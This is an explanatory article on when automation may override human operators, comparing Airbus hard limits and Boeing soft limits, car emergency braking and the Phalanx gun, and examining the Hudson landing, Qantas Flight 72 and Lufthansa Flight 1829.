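# Whether automation may override a human: aircraft, cars and air-defence weapons

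## What does it mean for automation to override a person?

Automation overrides a person when a machine stops or limits something its operator has commanded, or does something the operator has not commanded. Engineers have given this power to flight-control computers, car brakes, reactor safety systems and air-defence weapons, usually because operators react too slowly or make predictable mistakes. Some overrides end when the operator pushes harder on the controls, while others end only when somebody switches off a computer.

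On 15 January 2009 US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's La Guardia airport and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived, as the trade publication AIN reported in *NTSB* (2010). Just above the water he pulled his sidestick back to raise the nose and soften the touchdown, but the nose came up less than he had commanded. The A320's computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, because beyond a critical angle the wing stalls and loses lift. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account of the flight by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, says this protection inhibited the manoeuvre. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*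 (2010). It found that the angle at touchdown was still about 3.5 degrees below the 17.5-degree maximum, as reproduced in the pilots' forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*. The investigators added that the protection had let the captain pull fully back with no risk of a stall.

In cars, automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not braked enough. The driver may have been looking at the radio, for example. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes AEB as a system that switches itself on when time is short, overrides the driver and brings the car to a full stop.

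Warships use the Phalanx gun as an inner layer of defence against missiles that have got past the outer ones. According to the U.S. Navy, Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself, and then assess whether it has destroyed them.

### Who prevails, and over what

Final authority is the power to decide what happens when a machine's programmed criteria call for something other than what the person has commanded. It does not depend on how much work the machine does the rest of the time. *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, makes the same distinction between authority and autonomy. Autonomous automation carries out many operations once somebody has started it, while automation with authority does things that the operator cannot override.

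Yaw dampers, which counter the tendency of a swept-wing jet to swing sideways in a banked turn, act on their own but do not override the pilot. Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center noted in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) that they in effect run autonomously in all jets, although pilots can switch them off. The A320's stall protection, by contrast, changes nothing for nearly all of a flight, but overrides the pilot when it intervenes.

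On the Hudson, the computers performed a blocking override, because they limited something the pilot had commanded. Cars can have blocking overrides too. De Winter and colleagues mention intelligent speed adaptation, which limits engine power to keep the car within a safe or permitted speed. AEB performs an initiating override, because it does something the driver has not commanded. A person may not notice at once when a machine blocks a command. The NTSB found that Airbus's training did not cover how the protection could alter the aircraft's response to the stick, and its *Aircraft Accident Report* recommends that airlines flying Airbus aircraft teach this.

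Phalanx counts as an initiating override only in a limited sense. In an automatic engagement mode, a weapon fires at targets that meet preset criteria unless a person stops it, so a crew that selects the mode has in effect approved a class of targets beforehand. The gun seldom contradicts an order when it fires, because nobody has told it to hold fire. The mode removes the need for a separate order against each target but leaves the crew a veto. How useful the veto is depends on the veto window, the time in which a person can still stop an action the machine has begun or announced. If the window is shorter than the time somebody needs to notice, judge and press a button, the machine has final authority in practice, even if the crew holds it formally. The division of authority can also vary on the same gun. RTX's manufacturer page, *Last line of defense*, describes control stations on the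 Block 1B version from which operators can visually track and identify targets before engagement.

Limits can also be hard or soft. An operator cannot exceed a hard limit while the system is working normally, but can push through a soft one, which the machine only signals or resists. Billings illustrated the difference with fighters. The American F-16's computers preserve good handling up to a tightly set limit and stop the pilot there, while the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 let the pilot go further, with handling that gets progressively worse. Billings quoted Mikoyan's chief test pilot, who thought the softer design let pilots make the fullest use of their intellect and initiative but conceded that an air force would not necessarily prefer it. Among airliners, the National Research Council classed the A320's limits as hard and those of the MD-11 and Boeing 777 as soft.

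That definition applies only "while the system is working normally". Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that generates electricity, without having completed the emergency checklist. According to the NTSB findings that the FAA (2025) reproduces, this kept the A320 in "normal law", the control mode that includes stall protection. So the limit that held the nose down in the last seconds was active partly because the captain had started the power unit.

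### Four arrangements

A person and a machine can divide authority in four basic ways, which differ in what happens when one does nothing or tries to stop the other.

| Arrangement | Machine's criteria call for an action; person does nothing | Person commands an action; machine's criteria are against it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides and the machine advises | Nothing happens | The action goes ahead | Ground proximity warning |
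| The machine acts unless vetoed | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead, by hand | Phalanx in automatic mode; AEB that the driver can cancel |
| The machine can block the person | Nothing happens | The machine stops or limits it | A320 stall protection |
| Both must agree | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | A two-key launch, with a computer holding one key |

Advice, at the top of the table, can still be effective. Ground proximity warning systems only alert the crew, who must then make the aircraft climb. Yet Billings recorded that accidents in which crews flew aircraft under control into the ground declined sharply after the systems were introduced in 1975.

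AEB belongs in the same category as Phalanx only if the driver can cancel the braking. If the driver cannot, the car has final authority for those few seconds, an arrangement the table does not include.

The last two rows differ mainly in what happens when the machine fails. Under a blocking arrangement, the person's command passes unless the computer stops it, so a failed computer lets every command through, including fatal ones. Where both must agree, a failed computer lets nothing through. With a weapon, the first failure means the gun still fires on a mistaken order, and the second means the ship cannot defend itself.

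The National Research Council's example of joint agreement is two officers who must each turn a key before a ballistic missile can fire. Billings described a milder form, management by consent, in which the automation proposes the next step and waits for approval. The A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enables it. Under the opposite arrangement, which he called management by exception, the automation carries on unless the pilot objects. The automatic gun works this way. The two arrangements can produce identical flights for years, but if the pilot is distracted, an aircraft managed by consent stays at cruising height, while one managed by exception descends on schedule. Billings preferred consent as a way of keeping pilots involved, but he worried that their approval would become perfunctory.

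Human-factors engineers often use a different classification, the "levels of automation" of the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) gives a version in which the computer offers no help at level 1, recommends one course of action at level 4, carries it out on approval at level 5, allows a limited time for a veto at level 6, and acts while ignoring the human at level 9. The scale is useful for describing veto windows, but it has no level for a blocking override, because every level describes how far the machine goes with its own proposal rather than what it does to a person's. For example, a pilot flying an A320 by hand seems to belong near the manual end of the scale, yet cannot stall the aircraft while its "normal law" flight-control mode is active.

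### Two ways to be wrong

Any machine that can act or block will sometimes do so when it should not (a false intervention) and sometimes fail to do so when it should (a missed intervention). Sensors measure things like closing speed, and harmless situations can produce the same readings as dangerous ones, so any threshold designers choose will produce some errors of both kinds. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind increases the other.

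The National Research Council gives figures for a hypothetical warning system that detects 99.9 per cent of real hazards and sounds in 5.94 per cent of harmless situations. If one situation in a thousand is hazardous, a million situations include 1,000 hazards, and the system detects 999 of them. The other 999,000 situations are harmless, but the system sounds in about 59,300 of them. Only about one alarm in sixty is therefore true (the Council's own figure is 1 in 59).

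Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more hazards, and the same model can be used to calculate how many more. Signal detection theory expresses a system's sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of hazards detected, F is the share of harmless cases that set it off, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ is 3.09 − (−1.56), or 4.65. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, so F can fall only if H falls too. Lowering F to 0.1 per cent reduces H to about 94 per cent. Roughly half the alarms are then true, but the system misses 59 hazards in every thousand instead of one. Better sensors or software would raise d′ and could reduce both errors, so the trade-off is usual but not inevitable.

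Designers have made this trade with bad results. Software on the DC-9 reduced nuisance alarms by lowering the sensitivity of the wind-shear warning while the flaps were moving. In 1994, at Charlotte, North Carolina, the same software kept the warning from sounding during a severe microburst, a violent downdraught close to the ground.

These examples concern warnings, and a false warning can do fairly little harm. People learn to discount warnings that are often wrong. In a laboratory study that the Council cites, subjects responded more and more slowly to true alarms as the share of alarms that were true fell from 75 to 25 per cent. An override doesn't depend on anybody's response, so it takes effect even if the operator is distracted or sceptical. But this also means that nobody filters out its mistakes, and a false intervention brakes the car or fires the gun. Even afterwards, it isn't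 always obvious whether an intervention was a mistake. The A320's computers limited how far the nose could rise when it had 3.5 degrees to spare, which looks like a small false intervention, but the same software meant that the captain didn't have to judge the edge of a stall by feel, without engines, a few feet above a river.

### The pilot in command

US aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it (*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, Code of Federal Regulations, Title 14, section 91.3). In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations as far as the emergency demands, but must send a written report if the regulator asks for one. For US domestic airline flights, a further provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives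 the captain full control and authority "without limitation" over the other crewmembers.

That wording is about authority among people. It settles whether a captain must defer to a first officer but does not mention flight-control computers. The emergency clause has the same gap. It exempts the pilot from regulations, but no regulation can exempt anyone from a hard limit in software. A captain can therefore be the final authority in law but lack final authority, in the sense defined above, over how far the nose will rise.

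Billings turned the legal rule into a design principle. He defined human-centred automation as automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives, and his axiom was that the human operator must be in command. He reasoned that a pilot who is responsible for the safety of the flight needs the authority to secure it. To be in command, the pilot has to be involved in the operation, and being involved requires being informed. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. Billings recognised that people make mistakes too, and he wanted the automation to monitor the pilot as well. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, cites him in calling for automation that supports users and is not there merely because the technology exists.

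Billings argued for keeping people in charge because aircraft and computers fail in ways that nobody predicted, and people can reason by analogy about situations they have never met. He cited the catastrophic engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989 as the sort of event no designer had provided for. He was more cautious about hard limits than his axiom might suggest, and left the question open. A pilot might, very rarely, need to go to the structural limit of the aircraft or beyond it, and a hard limit would then give the designer ultimate command. But he also recognised that such emergencies are too rare to yield much evidence for either philosophy.

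The National Research Council was blunter about the axiom, observing that people may feel more comfortable knowing that a human is ultimately in charge, but that machines, unlike humans, are known for their reliability. A person may also be unable to shut a process down in the time available. The nuclear industry had already acted on that reasoning by making it standard practice to automate any safety action needed within ten minutes of a major event, while the operator watches, hands off. AEB and Phalanx have only seconds to act, so if speed settled the question, both would easily qualify for final authority. Sheridan agreed in part. He thought automation had better take control where a person must act within a well-defined window, if only to give the human time to recover. He was less sure that designers could define such situations well enough, or say how long the automation should wait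 before it took control.

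## How do Airbus and Boeing divide authority between pilot and computer?

Designers can largely define in advance when a computer should take over to prevent a stall or structural damage, because engineers and test pilots measure an airliner's stall angle and structural strength before it enters service. Sheridan doubted that designers could define such situations for machines in general. Airbus used these measurements to set limits the pilot cannot exceed, while Boeing had the same kind of measurements when it designed the 777 but let the pilot exceed the limits.

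Both designs depend on fly-by-wire. In older airliners, cables, rods and hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which work out how far each surface should move. Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire to its airliners with the A320 in 1988. One attraction was that removing cables saves weight, and therefore money. Air Facts, a flying magazine, estimates that on a typical 12-hour flight a 777's structure makes up about 40 per cent of its weight and the payload only 20 per cent. Fly-by-wire also requires the manufacturer to decide how the aircraft should respond when the pilot moves the controls. Engineers call that relationship a control law, and Airbus and Boeing wrote different ones.

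### A full pull on the Airbus sidestick

When a pilot pulls an Airbus sidestick, computers set the angle of the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. Albright's *Airbus Control Laws* quotes at length from Airbus's 2005 training manual for the A330 and A340, whose control laws closely resemble the A320's. At low speed the computers treat a pull as a request for a certain rate of rotation, and at high speed as a request for load factor, which is lift divided by weight, measured in g. Load factor is 1 g in level flight, and at 2.5 g everybody aboard feels two and a half times as heavy. With the stick centred, the computers hold 1 g and trim the aircraft themselves, so it keeps going where the pilot last pointed it.

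Suppose a pilot is descending at 300 knots with the flaps retracted, sees a hillside, and pulls the stick back to its stop. The computers raise the nose until the aircraft reaches 2.5 g and hold it there, although the wings could produce more at that speed. As the aircraft climbs, it slows and needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift. Small vanes on the fuselage measure that angle, and eventually the limit on it, rather than the 2.5 g limit, restricts the manoeuvre.

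Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) describes three angle-of-attack thresholds that Airbus engineers set in test flights. At the first, "alpha prot", automatic trimming stops and any extended speed brakes retract. If the pilot lets go of the stick here, the aircraft holds that angle and sinks gently. If the pilot keeps pulling back, the aircraft reaches "alpha floor", where the engines go to full thrust automatically. This thrust increase is an initiating override, while the rest of the sequence is blocking. The last threshold, "alpha max", is just short of the stall, and in normal law the pilot should not be able to pull the wing beyond it.

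When crews have to avoid terrain or another aircraft, Airbus tells them to use the system by applying full back stick as necessary, "without any limitation". Full back stick does not always produce the full angle of attack, as the Hudson landing showed.

The table gives the main limits in normal law. The load factor, pitch and speed figures come from the A330/A340 manual, and the bank figures come from The Airline Pilots' *A320 Flight Control Laws*, a set of notes for A320 crews.

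| Quantity | Limit | How the computers apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g with flaps and slats in; +2 g to 0 g with them out | They restrict how far the elevators move |
| Angle of attack | Alpha max: 17.5° for the A320 on the Hudson, at its weight and flap setting | Full back stick commands no more than this angle |
| Pitch | 30° nose up (25° at low speed), 15° nose down | Rotation slows over the last 5° |
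| Bank | 67°; 45° with angle-of-attack protection active; 40° with high-speed protection active | Above 33°, the aircraft rolls back to 33° when the pilot releases the stick |
| Speed | Slightly above the maximum operating speed | They add up to 1.75 g of nose-up demand, and forward stick loses its effect about 16 knots (or Mach 0.04) over |

The 67° bank limit roughly matches the 2.5 g load-factor limit, because the load factor in a level turn is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) explains that at high altitude the permitted angle of attack falls as Mach number rises, because the airflow starts to shake the aircraft at smaller angles. The rudder has no equivalent protection.

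### After a failure

The full set of hard limits applies only in normal law, which stays active after any single failure. After some double failures, such as the loss of two hydraulic systems, the aircraft switches to alternate law, which keeps the load-factor limit, removes the pitch limit, and replaces the hard protection against stalling and overspeeding with warnings. Bank protection remains after only some of these failures. After most triple failures, such as the loss of all three air-data computers, the aircraft enters direct law, in which the elevators move in proportion to the stick, the pilot trims by hand, and only the stall and overspeed warnings remain. If all the flight-control computers are lost, the crew can keep the aircraft roughly steady with the trim wheel and rudder pedals while they try to restore one.

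An Airbus pilot has the least protection when several things have already gone wrong. On Air France Flight 447, an A330, bad airspeed data disconnected the autopilot and put the aircraft into alternate law, and the crew stalled it. Airbus tells crews to treat any stall warning as real and begin recovery immediately, because the warning may mean the protection has been lost. According to Airbus, upgrades since 2020 have kept more alerts and protections working in alternate law across its fly-by-wire fleet.

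Even in normal law the software can have gaps. In 2019 the FAA issued a directive for two versions of the A320neo after analysis and laboratory tests showed that their angle-of-attack protection was less effective in certain configurations. If the crew also made particular manoeuvres, the nose could rise too far.

Airbus also has a control law for an aircraft that is far outside the normal range. The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law* lists the triggers, which include a bank of more than 125° and a nose more than 30° below the horizon. The computers then drop most protections so that the crew can recover, but they keep the load-factor limit.

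The Airbus has no single switch that lets the pilot leave normal law on purpose. A crew can do so by shutting down the equipment that supports it, but they have to work out which unit to switch off. The BFU, Germany's accident investigators, recorded that an A321 crew did this by switching off an air-data unit.

### The same pull in a 777

The Boeing 777 has a conventional control column that becomes harder to move as the aircraft approaches a limit. Its pitch control law, called C*U, also links the column to airspeed. According to the National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), moving the column in steady flight changes the speed, so a pilot who wants to fly slower has to hold it back or retrim. An Airbus trims itself as it slows, so its pilot does not have to hold the sidestick back until the aircraft reaches alpha prot, the angle of attack at which stall protection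 begins.

Ron Rogers, an A320 captain, compared the two designs in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999), written for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the North American pilots' union. When a 777 pilot pulls hard, Rogers wrote, the column force rises, but the pilot gets no separate warning that the aircraft has reached 2.5 g and can exceed it by continuing to pull. As the aircraft slows, a marker on the display shows how high the nose can go before the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column, warns of a stall. The pilot can pull past that warning and stall the aircraft, though it takes a lot of force. Boeing's terrain-escape procedure told crews to apply maximum thrust, level the wings, raise the nose to 20° and treat intermittent shaking as the upper limit.

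The 777 also has a guarded switch on the overhead panel that shuts off the primary flight computers and connects the pilot's controls directly to the surfaces. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an article in an aviation-safety encyclopedia, notes that this direct mode removes many of the computed limitations. The switch is for a pilot who no longer trusts the computers, and isn't needed just to pull more g.

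The difference may be due partly to the controls as well as to philosophy. Rogers mentioned unpublished research by Boeing and the research company Calspan suggesting that a gradually rising force works badly on a small stick that hardly moves. If so, once Airbus had chosen a sidestick, it may have had little choice but to use hard limits rather than a stiffer spring. This evidence is second-hand.

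Boeing gave 777 pilots final authority over the flight controls, but not always over engine thrust. Software on one of the 777's engine types capped thrust at the level the airline had bought, from about 74,000 to 84,000 pounds, and a crew with the lower rating could not get the higher one even in an emergency. At least one airline restricted its A319s in a similar way. The McDonnell Douglas MD-90 let pilots push the throttles through a bar to reach emergency thrust. Rogers thought the extra thrust mattered in windshear, and the simulator runs he reported support him. When United Airlines pilots flew an A320 simulator into windshear at about 550 feet, it lost 495 feet on average with the weaker engine setting and 395 feet with one roughly 10 per cent stronger.

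### A mountain ahead

The strongest case for letting a pilot exceed 2.5 g is when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Rogers argued that the impact would damage the structure more than the excess g would. Regulations require an airliner's structure to carry 50 per cent more than its design load before it fails, which raises 2.5 g to 3.75 g, or 3.8 as Rogers rounded it.

He also tried to show that the real margin might be larger. An A320 with a take-off weight of 169,750 pounds must be able to carry 2.5 times that weight, or 424,375 pounds, and must not break until the load is half as much again, about 636,560 pounds. Late in a flight the aircraft may weigh only 130,000 pounds, and 636,560 divided by 130,000 gives 4.9 g. But Rogers conceded, after talking to Airbus's head of engineering, that no engineering analysis supported this number. Total lift isn't the only load that can break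 an aircraft, since an engine mounting, for instance, carries the same engine however little fuel is left.

The table estimates how much the extra g would help an aircraft descending at 5° and 300 knots whose pilot wants to climb at 20°. A load factor n bends the flight path upwards at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/V, where γ is the angle of climb or descent, V is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The estimates assume, unrealistically, that the load comes on at once and the speed stays constant. The first row uses the rotation rate of 3° per second that pilots of conventional airliners learn for this manoeuvre.

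| Pull | Load factor | Time to reach a 20° climb | Height once all are climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° per second | about 1.8 g | 8.3 seconds | about 400 feet below the Airbus |
| Airbus, full back stick | 2.5 g | 4.5 seconds | (baseline) |
| To the structural margin | 3.75 g | 2.5 seconds | about 220 feet above the Airbus |

A real aircraft slows down as it climbs, so the true gaps would be smaller. Still, 220 feet could be enough to clear a ridge, and Rogers was right that a hard limit gives up some height. But a pilot who hesitates for one second before pulling up loses about as much, and one who follows the conventional technique loses more.

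The argument for the hard limit is that an Airbus pilot can pull the stick to the stop without having to judge how hard to pull. According to the training manual, airline pilots aren't used to flying by g, and in emergencies they tend to pull hesitantly at first and then too hard. Most airliners have no g meter.

Rogers gave the example of an American Airlines Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 while its crew were trying to climb away. The 757 has conventional controls. According to calculations in the accident report, the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point of impact if the crew had held the nose exactly at the angle where the stick shaker starts. That angle is difficult to hold by hand, and the crew had left the speed brakes out. An Airbus would have held its own maximum angle and retracted the brakes automatically.

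The extra g is also available only at fairly high speed. A wing can produce at most (V/Vs)² g before it stalls, where V is the airspeed and Vs is the stalling speed in level flight. An aircraft therefore can't reach 2.5 g below about 1.6 times its stalling speed, or 237 knots if it stalls at 150. Airliners approach the runway at roughly 1.23 times their stalling speed, where the wing stalls at about 1.5 g, so being allowed to pull 3 g wouldn't help a pilot avoid a hill at that speed.

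### The union flies both designs

Evaluation pilots for ALPA's committee flew simulated terrain escapes in an A330-200 at Airbus's test centre in Toulouse and in a 777-300 at Boeing's in Seattle. They wanted to know whether the escape technique developed for conventional aircraft suited fly-by-wire ones, and which technique got the best performance from each design.

In the A330, pulling the stick fully back gave better and more consistent results than rotating at the conventional 3° per second, with no greater risk of exceeding a limit. In the 777, an aggressive pull to 17.5° also generally worked better than the slower rotation. Rogers reported no distinct advantage for soft limits in open-loop tests, in which the pilot makes a set input and lets the aircraft respond. In closed-loop tests, in which the pilot keeps adjusting to reach a target, pilots reached the target sooner and more consistently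 in the A330. The 777 could pitch faster and pull more g, and it spent less time below its starting height, but it didn't necessarily lose less height.

The committee nevertheless preferred the 777's soft limits. It called this a subjective judgement, made because situations could arise that the designers had not foreseen. Ideally, it wanted full stick to produce the Airbus response and an override to give the pilot any remaining capability the aircraft had.

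These results deserve some weight because they went against ALPA's own campaign for pilot authority. A terrain escape should have been the union's strongest case. But the pilots knew what was coming, so the tests reveal little about unforeseen emergencies, which were the committee's whole reason for wanting an override. The evaluation also found that none of the American operators of fly-by-wire Airbuses had been following the manufacturer's full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. Their pilots were accepting the restriction on their authority without using the performance it was meant to give them.

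### Rogers, Lauber and the override button

Later in 1999 the trade magazine Aviation Today contrasted Rogers's views with those of John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington. Rogers wanted a button on the sidestick. One press would raise the limit from 2.5 to 3 g, and a second to 3.5 g.

Rogers argued mainly that designers can't anticipate everything. The F-16's designers had not predicted a deep stall that the fighter later entered. Its hard limits left the pilot too little control to recover, so ejecting was the only option until engineers added a manual override. Airbus had assumed that an A300's roll rate would never change faster than a set threshold. When it did during an upset, the monitoring software reset itself and the cockpit displays temporarily went blank. Rogers also argued that Airbus would not have written the abnormal-attitude law, which is for an aircraft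 outside the envelope, if it really believed its protections would always keep the aircraft inside.

Lauber accepted that there were probably circumstances the designers had not foreseen. But he said that the big killers were flying into terrain and losing control, and Airbus had designed its limits against those. A typical airline pilot can go a whole career rarely exceeding 1.25 g, he argued, so why invite that pilot into an unfamiliar regime at the worst possible moment? He compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which take some control away from the driver and stop the vehicle better. (Rogers replied that pilots can switch the anti-skid off.)

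The first of Lauber's two specific objections to the button was that another half-g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". This objection holds against a button that switches off all the protections, which is what Rogers had suggested in his ALPA paper. It is much weaker against a button that raises only the load-factor limit, because the angle-of-attack limit would still keep the wing from stalling.

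His second objection, which was harder to answer, was that airlines would have to teach pilots when to use such a button, and nobody had the evidence to write a procedure or design the training. Somebody would have to decide when a pilot should press it, and estimate how often pilots would damage an aircraft by pressing it when 2.5 g was enough. Rogers did have evidence from a simulated upset in a Boeing 727, in which the recovery peaked at around 3.5 to 4 g and still took more than 5,000 feet. That simulation shows that extra g can help, but not that startled airline pilots would ask for it at the right time. However, airlines couldn't gather operational data without a button, so if they needed that data first, Lauber's objection would rule out the button permanently, whatever its merits. The obvious solution would have been a simulator trial with ordinary airline pilots, although simulators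 are least reliable at the edges of the flight envelope.

### China Airlines Flight 006

Both men had to address an incident from February 1985. A China Airlines Boeing 747SP bound for Los Angeles was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outboard right engine failed. The three remaining engines pushed the aircraft unevenly, and the autopilot countered with more and more left aileron. In Aviation Today's account, the autopilot reached its limits and disconnected, and the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. It fell to about 9,000 feet in two minutes, experiencing 5 g, before the crew regained control. It lost all of one elevator, three-quarters of the other and large parts of the horizontal stabiliser. The crew landed it in San Francisco.

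Rogers took this as proof that a pilot may need more than 2.5 g and that an aircraft can survive it. Lauber replied that an Airbus would never have rolled over. Long before that point, he said, an A340's low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and let the aircraft descend to regain speed.

Lauber's answer is convincing for this accident, which began with a slow loss of speed that software could have caught. But it's an argument for low-speed protection, which an aircraft with soft limits can also have. It doesn't address upsets with an external cause, such as the severe wake turbulence that worried Rogers. An Airbus in the same dive would still have had its load-factor limit, even in the abnormal-attitude law.

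Despite the 5 g figure, a rough calculation suggests that the crew could probably have recovered within that 2.5 g limit over the ocean, though perhaps not over high mountains. At constant speed, an aircraft pulling out of a vertical dive loses a height of (V²/g) × ln[n/(n − 1)]. At 500 knots, that is about 11,300 feet at 2.5 g and 4,900 feet at a steady 5 g. The difference is 6,400 feet, and the crew had 9,000 feet to spare. The actual difference would have been smaller, because the 5 g was a peak rather than a steady pull.

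The 747's 5 g was also well beyond the 3.75 g that the rules require a structure to survive. The parts that broke off were the ones the crew needed to raise the nose, so their recovery took luck as well as force on the controls. Rogers's two-press button, which stopped at 3.5 g, wouldn't have let them reach 5 g either.

Larger samples don't settle whether hard limits are safer than soft ones. Airbus claims that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent in the latest generation of airliners with flight-envelope protection. But it lists Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among those aircraft, so the figure doesn't compare the two approaches. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in many other ways, so envelope protection may not explain the whole fall.

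*The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation* (Brennan and Li, 2017) compared the two manufacturers using confidential reports that crews had sent to NASA. Brennan and Li selected 94 reports for each manufacturer, of which 178 in total were usable. Automation set off the event in 61 of the Airbus reports and 45 of the Boeing ones, while mechanical faults were more common in the Boeing reports. They found no indication that either philosophy had harmed crews. That is mildly reassuring, but a sample this small, drawn from reports about automation in general, is unlikely to include even one case of a pilot who needed 3 g and couldn't get it.

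Pilots' opinions are not much help in judging between the two designs, because pilots tend to prefer whatever they fly. Tenney and colleagues (1995, cited in Brennan and Li) surveyed Airbus, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas crews, and only the Airbus pilots favoured hard limits.

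## What does the accident record show about computers that overrule pilots?

Accident investigators have better evidence than pilots' preferences, because a flight recorder stores the sensor readings, the movement of the elevators and the position of the sidestick. But they know the failures in detail and mostly have to guess at the successes, because an override that injures somebody leads to a long official report, whereas one that prevents a stall may leave only an entry in an airline's files.

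### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose dropped sharply twice, although neither pilot had pushed the stick forward. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, attributes both dives to false data from one of the aircraft's three air-data units, combined with a flaw in the flight computers' software.

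The three units supply the computers with speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. About two minutes before the first dive, unit 1 began sending intermittent false values, probably because it was labelling the value of one quantity as another. The recorded angle of attack went from 2.1° to 50.6° and back to 2.1° in three successive one-second samples. The unit flagged these readings as valid. The other two units worked normally for the whole flight.

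Two good units should be able to outvote a bad one, and the simplest way to arrange that is to use the middle of the three values. Airbus's designers had a reason not to. As the ATSB explains, sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, so when the aircraft flies slightly sideways both can be wrong by the same amount, and the middle value will then be wrong too. The designers used this procedure instead:

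1. The computers average sensors 1 and 2 and limit how fast the result can change.
2. If either sensor strays too far from the middle value of all three, the computers hold the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds end, they take one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2, with no rate limit and no comparison with sensor 3, and then return to step 1.
4. If a sensor stays wrong for more than a second, they reject its unit for the rest of the flight.

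Under these rules, a single short spike has no effect and a lasting fault leads to rejection, but a second short spike is accepted as valid if it is present when the 1.2 seconds end. On the Qantas flight, the computers averaged 50.6° from sensor 1 with 2.3° from sensor 2 and got about 26°, well beyond the stall. Stall protection then commanded 4° of nose-down elevator. A separate function, which counters the tendency of swept-wing jets to pitch up at high Mach numbers, added 6°.

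The autopilot had already disconnected, and the captain pulled back on the stick at once. According to Airbus's simulations, his stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first dive and 2.8 seconds in the second. That was long enough for vertical acceleration to reach −0.8 g, which threw almost everybody who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine of the twelve crew were injured, twelve of them seriously.

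Between the dives, the crew followed the instructions on their screens and reset a flight-control computer that was working as designed. After the second dive, fault messages scrolled past too fast for them to deal with, and false stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding. The crew switched the same computer off at the suggestion of engineers in Sydney, but this made no difference. Shutting down unit 1 would have ended the spikes, but nothing on the flight deck clearly identified that unit as their source. The second dive put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the stall protection but left the anti-pitch-up function working, with its 6° of elevator.

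The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. It concluded that the flaw fell within the permitted probability for a "hazardous" failure, usually no more than one in ten million flight hours. However, a single event is weak evidence that the design meets that limit. Even if the true rate were one in six million hours, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no more than one event in 28 million hours. The investigators had stronger grounds for concluding that spikes of this kind could not have set off the stall protection just above a runway. Below 500 feet the protection waits two seconds before it acts, and the system rejects any unit whose spike lasts more than one second. Airbus has since redesigned the software so that bad data from any one unit no longer affects it, according to the ATSB's *Angle or attack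 processing algorithm*.

### Two frozen vanes

In the second case, the failure developed more slowly and the crew had time to investigate it. Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao in the rain on 5 November 2014. According to Airbus's analysis in the BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), two of the three angle-of-attack vanes froze in place at about 4.5° as the aircraft climbed through 19,500 feet.

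At first this did no harm, because 4.5° is a normal angle. But the angle at which stall protection starts, alpha prot, falls as Mach number rises. At Mach 0.675 it was 4.2°, so the 4.5° reading was now 0.3° inside the protected range. The autopilot stayed engaged because its own threshold is a degree higher. The co-pilot noticed that the speed scale looked wrong, disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose slightly. Disconnecting the autopilot activated the protection immediately, so the dive began when a pilot took manual control.

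Normally the protection lowers the nose until the measured angle returns to alpha prot. With the vanes frozen, lowering the nose didn't change the measurement, so the computers kept lowering it. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot went off, he told the commander that the aircraft was hardly responding. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet. Meanwhile, the computers had rejected the third air-data unit, the only one with a working vane, because its readings differed from those of the other two.

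The commander then had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to keep the aircraft level. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook. They reset two computers, without effect, and exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who first suggested switching off air-data unit 3, which was working correctly. Switching it off changed nothing. The technicians then looked at the angle-of-attack values, which the aircraft had transmitted automatically, and realised that vanes 1 and 2 had probably frozen. At 08:59, about 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off unit 2. The aircraft went into alternate law, the commander could let go of the stick, and nobody was hurt.

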